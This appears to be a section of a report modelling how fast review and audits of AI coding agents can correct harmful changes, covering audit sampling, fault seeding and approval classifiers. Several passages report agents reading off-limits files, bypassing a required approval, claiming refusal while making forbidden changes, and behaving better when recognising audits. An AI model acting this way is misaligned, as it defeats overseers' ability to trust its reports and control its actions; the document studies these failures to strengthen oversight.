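Gao and colleagues found that, among people working with AI, newcomers (those who had written none of a project's existing code) received the least attention from reviewers. 87% of their merged changes got no outside review or comment, compared with 61% for the half of established contributors who had written the most code. The average merged change from a newcomer using AI waited about four hours, compared with nearly four days for one from a newcomer working without AI. Gao and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have used AI mainly for easy tasks, but they did not check this.

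Nobody may understand a change even after it has been reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented team whose agents wrote most of a system for choosing the best version of an AI model. Every change was reviewed and every test passed. When a test run ended early, the system filled in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could win. The team leader believed that the system excluded such runs, and nobody on the team knew whether one had ever won.

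Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to explain it without AI help. A serious failure to explain the work would halt any release that depended on it. No AI company has tried this yet, and the auditors would need deep expertise and access to company secrets.

### Whether AI reviewers lighten the load

An AI reviewer could save people time, but it could also create more work for them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied public projects after the code-hosting site GitHub introduced its Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. The study compared 689 maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, with 1,902 others who never used the tool.

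After adopting the tool, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with about 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising, but most of these came from simple rule-based programs, such as those that update a project's dependencies, and not from AI agents.

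Copilot's reviews had a mixed effect on how quickly pull requests were merged. At any given moment, a human's pull request was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, while an automated account's was about 21% less likely. The benefit also shrank as changes got larger, and agents often produce large changes. Maintainers chose whether to use Copilot, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work, so these differences may not all be due to the tool.

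Developers report a similar split. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed 24. Among those who answered questions about AI review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the most to review had the most reason to try it.

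In the same survey, about 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said, this had become more common, while 19% said it had become less common. These are self-reports from the minority who answered the invitation, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

Part of the difficulty comes from the people submitting the changes. Of those asked, 49% said authors were now unable to explain a change more often, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described coaching an AI through the person who submitted the change, who passed the comments along and took no responsibility for the result. In a survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reviewers wanted AI-written changes to have a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence of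 testing and a person who would take responsibility for them afterwards. They did not reject such changes on principle.

A company can raise its review capacity without hiring anyone by requiring clear explanations of changes. If a clear explanation cuts the time needed to review a change from 30 minutes to 15, a reviewer can examine twice as many such changes in a day. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors get an AI review and fix what it finds before they ask a colleague to look.

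### How late the check comes

At the company that doubled its output, careful review became rarer and slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a human comment took at least 63 hours from the first saved edit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable changes did, although they did not go through more rounds of revision.

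This kind of waiting delays work but does little harm to the system, because the change has not yet taken effect. Harmful changes build up when correction is delayed after merging. By then, a change may have already received most of the attention it will ever get. Bodkin and colleagues checked two quarters of data and found that more than 97% of the reviews, comments and merges they could observe had happened within eight weeks of submission. A fault that isn't caught in those weeks will probably stay until something breaks, somebody complains or an audit finds it.

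An agent's misbehaviour can go unnoticed in the same way. Claude Fable 5 read off-limits files, and nobody noticed until a later model did the same.

At the invented company, 6 harmful changes enter the system each day, so each extra day of average delay adds 6 to the long-run stock of uncorrected changes. If staff took 45 days to notice a harmful change and one day to repair it, the stock would be 276. Halving the repair time would reduce the stock by 3, while halving the time to notice would reduce it by 135.

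A company that measures its delays from a list of repaired faults will usually underestimate them, because the faults that have lasted longest may still be in the system and missing from the list. Growth makes this worse. If inflow grows at a rate g and a constant share μ of the stock disappears each day, the average age of the faults that disappear today is

1/(μ + g)

and not the true average lifetime, 1/μ. With the company's removal rate of 2.16% a day and an inflow that doubles every 120 days, the list would show an average of about 37 days, although the true figure is 46. Most of the faults in a growing system are recent, so most of those that anyone has had time to remove are recent too.

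Public lists of AI incidents have the same gap, since nobody can list an incident before discovering it. They also add a delay between discovery and disclosure. Suppose an agent publishes a faulty package, the agent's developer finds out after 60 days, and the public finds out after 90. The developer can stop the agent on day 60, but other firms that installed the package cannot start looking for it until day 90 unless they notice the fault themselves.

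### Repairs that add faults

Finding a fault quickly helps only if the repair leaves the system better. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in how people normally viewed their mail. The team realised this only after accepting the change.

Suppose that each removal of a harmful change adds b new ones on average. The stock then follows

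dS/dt = λ − μ(1 − b)S

and its ceiling rises from λ/μ to λ/(μ(1 − b)). If b is 0.5, every two removals add one new fault, so the system improves half as fast as the repair records suggest. If b is 1, removal achieves nothing, and the stock grows by the full inflow every day.

New faults do even more damage when repair capacity is limited, because they join the queue. If 6 original faults arrive each day and staff can repair 7, they have capacity for only one more repair a day. The table shows the effect on the two earlier models.

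| New faults per repair (b) | Ceiling with a constant removal rate | Average backlog with 7 repairs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 278 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 309 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 398 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 557 | no limit |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

With a fixed capacity, the backlog has no limit once b reaches one in seven, or about 14%. A team with more spare capacity could tolerate a higher b. At 12 repairs a day, b would have to reach 50% before the backlog had no limit.

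The first model may be too pessimistic, because in it ordinary rewriting adds faults at the same rate as deliberate repair. The company's original harm rate may already include the faults that agents make while rewriting. If only the staff's repairs added faults, the ceiling would pass 400 at a b of about 0.65 instead of 0.3.

Managers could not detect this problem by counting repairs. At a b of 0.5 and a constant removal rate, the company would eventually remove 12 faults a day instead of 6, but its stock of faults would also be twice as large. Managers who saw fixes double might conclude that the clean-up was going well. For the same reason, the rise in bug fixes that He and colleagues recorded could reflect either progress or extra work.

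None of these studies measures b. Liu and colleagues found that AI-written commits added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed, but those commits covered all kinds of work, including new features, so the ratio is weak evidence about changes meant to repair something.

### Changing work that was already right

A reviewer can also do damage by trying to repair something that was never broken. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of judgment in thirteen AI models. Each model had to choose the best of four designs for a system that runs language models. It could consult a simulator that predicted how each design would perform, but the researchers had put an error into the simulator.

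The 58 problems came in pairs. In one problem of each pair, the simulator's error changed its predictions but it still recommended the right design, while in the other the error made it recommend the wrong one. A model therefore could not solve both by always trusting or always rejecting the simulator. After a model chose a design, the researchers asked it to review its choice and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered.

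The review helped the strongest models return to sound recommendations they had wrongly abandoned, but it led several other models to make new errors. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ended with scores close to those they had achieved with an accurate simulator. Other models did much worse. Based on the summary scores that Hwang and colleagues report, GPT-6 Sol's final choice was right in about 95% of the problems where the simulator's recommendation was sound and 37% of those where it was wrong. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 77% and 57%.

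On the test's even mix, both models did better than always following the simulator. In practice most work may be sound, which would change the comparison. The next table applies the same success rates to other mixes.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Always follow | GPT-6 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% right | 66% | 67% |
| 20% | 80% | 83% | 73% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% | 75% |
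| 5% | 95% | 92% | 76% |

Once fewer than about 12% of the recommendations are wrong, GPT-6 Sol's judgment does more harm than good. For Grok 4.7 the threshold is about 29%. More generally,

new errors per correction = (share of work that is sound × chance of damaging it) ÷ (share that is faulty × chance of repairing it)

When faults are rare, a reviewer can add many more errors than it corrects. If one piece of work in a thousand is faulty, and an AI reviewer repairs 37% of the faulty pieces and damages 5% of the sound ones, it would add about 135 errors for each one it corrected. If the same reviewer saw only work that a test had flagged as suspicious, and half of that work was faulty, it would add about 0.14 errors per correction.

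Real clean-up differs from this experiment in ways that could make it safer. The models answered multiple-choice questions about one kind of system and repaired no code. The simulator contained an error in every problem the reviewers faced, so the models had some reason for suspicion even when the recommendation was right. They also received no feedback between their first and second choices, whereas a programmer can test a repair and discard it if it fails.

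Tests offer less protection when a repair breaks something they do not cover, as with the mail fault. An agent cleaning up stored memories might have no test at all, because a note about why a team made a decision cannot be run like a program. A company can reduce the risk by having agents only report suspected faults and having a person approve each repair, but this adds work for the same reviewers, who are already short of time.

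## What an operator would have to measure, and which numbers matter most

Nobody has published all the relevant numbers for a single system, which is partly why people disagree about whether correction will keep up with harmful changes. A company with limited staff time would want to measure the most important ones first. The methods below suit ordinary mistakes better than sabotage, because an agent that hides its changes may also behave differently when it expects an audit.

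### How much each improvement helps

The long-run stock of harmful changes is the product of the number of episodes, the harm rate, the share of harmful changes that gets past review, and their mean lifetime. Halving the number of episodes, the harm rate or the mean lifetime alone therefore halves the stock. The table compares several improvements at the invented company.

| Improvement | Inflow per day | Long-run stock |
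|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 278 |
| Half as many episodes, or half the harm rate | 3 | 139 |
| Half the mean lifetime | 6 | 139 |
| Staff repair 2% of the stock a day instead of 1% | 6 | 190 |
| Reviewers check every episode instead of 80% | 5 | 232 |
| Reviewers catch 75% of harmful changes instead of 50% | 4 | 186 |

Doubling the staff's repairs does not halve the stock, because ordinary rewriting already does more than half of the removal.

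The same improvement in review cuts inflow by a larger fraction when review is already good. Raising the caught share, cd, from 0.40 to 0.45 means that 55% of harmful changes get through instead of 60%, which cuts inflow by about 8%. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 means that 5% get through instead of 10%, which halves inflow. Each improvement stops an extra half a harmful change a day, but after the second, the company could run twice as many episodes with no more inflow than before.

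Better review does not stop the kinds of harmful change that reviewers never recognise. Suppose one harmful change in ten is like this. Even if reviewers checked every episode and caught all the others, one a day would get through. If staff never found these changes either, and rewriting removed half of the remaining ones every 60 days, about 87 would build up. With a half-life of three years, the median Gurov found for lines of public code, about 1,580 would build up.

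Cleanup fails once harmful changes arrive faster than people can correct them, because the backlog then grows without limit. Running fewer episodes would reduce the number of harmful changes, but not by much if the company cuts the wrong episodes. In the earlier example, where 1% of episodes made 89% of the harmful changes, halving that 1% would reduce the total by about 45%, while halving the other 99% would reduce it by only about 5%.

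### What a clean audit shows

To estimate the harm rate, the company can pick finished episodes at random and examine what each one left behind. If the harm rate were p, the chance of finding no harm in n episodes would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the company audits n episodes and finds no harm, it can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 3/n, provided that its audits miss nothing. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to doctors who have not yet seen a particular complication.

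By this rule, 3,000 clean audits put the limit at 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same calculation for false alarms and gives the exact minimum as 2,995. At half an hour each, 3,000 audits would take one person about nine months.

The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the actual rate. A company that audited only 100 episodes and found nothing would get a limit of 3% because it had checked so few. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns of a similar problem in drug safety, where the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in trials look more common than it is.

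If the company's true harm rate is 0.1%, it should expect to find about three harmful changes in 3,000 audits. Finding three would give a 90% confidence interval of 0.03% to 0.26% for the harm rate, so the ceiling on the stock of harmful changes could be anywhere from 76 to about 720.

Audits also miss things. If they catch only half of the harmful changes they examine, the limit doubles to 0.2%, and the company needs 6,000 clean audits to get back to 0.1%. False alarms push the estimate the other way. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which deals with the same problem in disease surveys, gives a formula that allows for both errors:

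share of audits that raise an alarm = f + (s − f)p

Let s be the chance that an audit catches a real harmful change, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm. With s at 50%, f at 0.2% and a harm rate of 0.1%, 3,000 audits would raise about 7.5 alarms, about 6 of them false, so staff would have to confirm each alarm before counting it.

Episodes from the same project count for less than independent ones, because they tend to go wrong together. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the correction for animals in herds. The effective sample is the actual sample divided by

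1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number sampled from each group and ρ, here a correlation, measures how alike the members of a group are. If the company audited 30 episodes from each of 100 projects and ρ were 0.1, its 3,000 audits would be worth about 770, and the limit would rise to roughly 0.39%.

### Auditing the right episodes in the right way

A random sample includes too little rare, risky work to measure its harm rate well. If 1% of episodes are risky, 3,000 random audits include only about 30 of them. Even if the audits find no harm in those 30, the harm rate among risky episodes could still be 9%. The company would do better to audit risky work separately.

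An agent might also recognise an audit and behave better during it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives a formula for the resulting error. If an agent recognised 90% of audits and made 90% fewer harmful changes during those, a true harm rate of 0.5% would appear as 0.095%. The paper proposes drawing the sample from real work, fixing the selection secretly in advance and revealing it only afterwards. The proposal rests on proofs and simulated data, and nobody has tested it on a working system.

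Repeating a set of audits until it comes out clean defeats its purpose. An agent with a harm rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 audits, even if the audits detect every harm. If the company ran the full set 20 times, the chance of at least one clean result would be 64%. A result also applies only to the model, tools and permissions that the company audited, so the company has to start again if it changes the model.

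Auditors need to check what an agent changed as well as what it reported. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared the state of a simulated company's databases before and after 2,128 runs by agents on nine models. Agents from one family of models sometimes made a forbidden change while saying they had refused. Damage also varied from run to run. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 bypassed a required approval in 5 of 32 runs. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take 18 runs without a bypass. Khurdi chose tasks that gave agents an opportunity to do damage, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work.

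According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a developer's reported harm rate of 0% does not establish that no harm occurred unless the developer also gives the number of trials and the rounding rule. At a harm rate of 0.004%, the invented company's agents would make 146 harmful changes a year, but a report rounded to two decimal places would show 0.00%.

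### Planting faults to test reviewers

The company can estimate the catch probability by planting faults and counting how many its reviewers find. Software engineers have used this method, called fault seeding, since the 1970s. If reviewers find 25 of 50 planted faults, the catch probability is about 50%, with a plausible range of 36% to 64%. At 80% coverage, the company's inflow would then be between 4.9 and 7.1 harmful changes a day.

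Anthropic has published figures of this kind for Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to allow each action. In a test reported by the website Hyrax, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

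If the invented company's reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful changes, its inflow would be 8.9 a day and its ceiling would be 413. If they caught 89%, the ceiling would be 134. Reviewing code is a different task from approving commands, so these figures are not forecasts, but a company that assumes its reviewers catch half of all harmful changes could be badly wrong.

The result also depends on which faults are tested. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on different cases, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

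Planted faults need to resemble real ones. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, requires artificial faults to pass an admissibility check before they count toward a score. A company also needs to list every fault it plants and set a date for removing each one, or the test itself will leave harmful changes behind.

### Counting faults that nobody has found

An operator can estimate the stock of harmful changes with capture–recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark a catch, release it and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying the method to software inspection.

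Suppose that two reviewers search the same part of the system independently. One finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If that reviewer finds 40% of all faults, the 20 found are 40% of 50:

estimated total = 30 × 20/12 = 50

Together they found 38, so about 12 remain undiscovered. Because the counts are small, the total could plausibly be as high as 61. If the reviewers searched a random fifth of the company's system, the estimate for the whole system would be about 250.

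The estimate will be too low if the reviewers share blind spots. If there were another 50 faults that neither could recognise, their lists would be the same, but the true total would be 100. Two copies of one AI model would be a poor choice of reviewers, since copies tended to fail together in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrated on access rights and the other on calculations, they might have only 4 faults in common, which would imply a total of 150.

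More reviewers improve the estimates, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for usable ones at four. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for some faults being harder to find, or some reviewers being better at finding them. None of these versions can count a fault that no reviewer would recognise.

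If the number of unrepaired faults and the rate of new ones are both fairly steady, dividing the number by the rate gives the mean lifetime of a fault. With 250 unrepaired faults and 6 new ones a day, that is about 42 days. This estimate includes old faults that a list of completed repairs would miss because they haven't been fixed yet.

### What to measure first

| Parameter | How to measure it | Nearest evidence | Uncertainty |
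|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate (p) | Audit random episodes, with extra audits of risky work | Rates from under 0.0001% to 8.2%, for different events | Very high |
| Review coverage (c) | Count changes that someone other than the author checked in advance | 72% of AI pull requests in public projects | Low, once the company defines a review |
| Catch probability (d) | Plant realistic faults | 13.6% for people, 89% for a classifier, on dangerous commands | High, and different for each kind of fault |
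| Inflow (λ) | Audit changes that have passed review | 1.7% of AI-written commits added a security issue | High |
| Stock (S) | Have several independent reviewers search the same sample | 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed in 20 projects | High, especially for hidden faults |
| Removal rate (μ) | Follow a batch of faults, including those still present | 22.7% of issues from AI-written commits remained | High for durable faults |
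| Correction delay | Trace each fault back to the episode that made it | From hours to over a year in individual cases | High, because undiscovered faults are missing |
| Correction capacity (C) | Time a large practice clean-up | No direct figure | Moderate |
| Point of no return (K) | Practise restoring the system from backups | Lake models, not software | Very high |
| Hazard rate (h) | Record disasters and near misses | About 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible | Very high |

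Review coverage is the easiest of these to measure, but measuring it precisely helps little. The harm rate deserves more effort, because the stock is proportional to it and even 3,000 audits can leave the rate uncertain by a factor of nine. The half-life of durable faults is just as important, because a longer one can raise the ceiling more than tenfold. The company also needs at least a rough value for the point of no return to tell whether a stock of 278 is safe.

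### Time left and time needed

People can correct a particular system in time if they finish before the stock of harmful changes reaches the point of no return. The full correction delay includes the time they take to notice the build-up, trace its cause, agree on a response and finish the clean-up. If the company audits every 30 days, then needs a week to find the cause and agree on a response, and ten days to clean up, the full delay is up to 47 days.

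The next table shows how long the stock takes to reach two possible points of no return, starting from zero.

| Harm rate | Average time to reach 200 | Average time to reach 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | never | never |
| 0.1% | 59 days | never |
| 0.15% | 30 days | 147 days |
| 0.26% | 15 days | 37 days |

If the harm rate is 0.1% and the point of no return is 200, the company has 12 days to spare on average, though there is about a 4% chance that the stock has passed 200 by day 47. At 0.15%, the stock reaches 200 around the time of the first audit. Three findings in 3,000 audits would be compatible with every row of the table, so the company could not yet tell whether its response was fast enough.

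A system that already holds S₀ harmful changes has less time:

t = (1/μ) ln[(λ/μ − S₀)/(λ/μ − K)]

With 150 harmful changes today and a limit of 200, the company has about 23 days left, so a 47-day response is too slow. Growth in the number of episodes leaves even less time to respond, because well before the total reaches 200, freezing the number of episodes will no longer be enough to keep the total under the limit.

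The company can measure the delay with a drill. It would put a harmless fault into the live system and record when staff noticed, traced and repaired it. If nobody noticed the fault before the date set for removing it, the company would learn only that the delay was longer than the drill.

### Setting the limits

The company can use these measurements to set a limit on volume. To keep the average stock below K, it can run at most Kμ/(p(1 − cd)) episodes a day. With K at 200 and the usual assumptions, that is about 7,200 episodes. Keeping the average three standard deviations below 200, to allow for random variation, lowers the limit to about 5,800. If the company also used a cautious harm rate of 0.26%, the limit would be about 2,200. Four times as many audits with the same proportion of findings would reduce the cautious rate to 0.16% and raise the limit to about 3,600, so the extra work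 the agents could do can justify the extra audits.

Audits have to be frequent enough to keep the stock of harmful changes from passing the limit between them. If each audit finds half of the harmful changes and nothing else removes any, the company must audit at least every 16 days to stay below 200 on average, or every 6 days if the harm rate is 0.26%. Auditing every 10 days would also cut the full response delay from 47 days to 27, while doing the clean-up twice as fast would cut it by only 5 days.

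At its constant removal rate, the company would need backups going back 214 days to have a clean restore point for 99% of harmful changes when it removes them. For durable faults, it might also keep a few monthly backups for several years and regularly practise restoring them.

Resetting an agent's surroundings between attempts can also let the same safety tests support more attempts in real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. In its example, the agent fails all ten test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results are enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that conclusion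 for only 10 attempts. The result assumes that each step is no easier in real use than in the tests. A company that wants its agents' code to last could still erase temporary files and withdraw login details after each episode.

None of these limits stops a single irreversible act, which needs approval in advance. At the earlier invented rate of one disaster per ten million irreversible actions, the company had a 25% chance of disaster in a year. If people checked all 8,000 irreversible actions a day but caught only 13.6% of the disastrous ones, the risk would still be 22%. An automated checker that caught 89% would lower it to about 3%.

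The checker could also leave people with fewer decisions to make. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured on ordinary tool calls, it would wrongly stop about 32 of the 8,000 actions a day, few enough for someone to examine properly. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If the checker missed 81% of disastrous actions, as it did in the outside test, the yearly risk would be 21%. The company would have to plant realistic requests in its approval queue, with the actions disabled, to find out which figure is closer to the truth for its own work.
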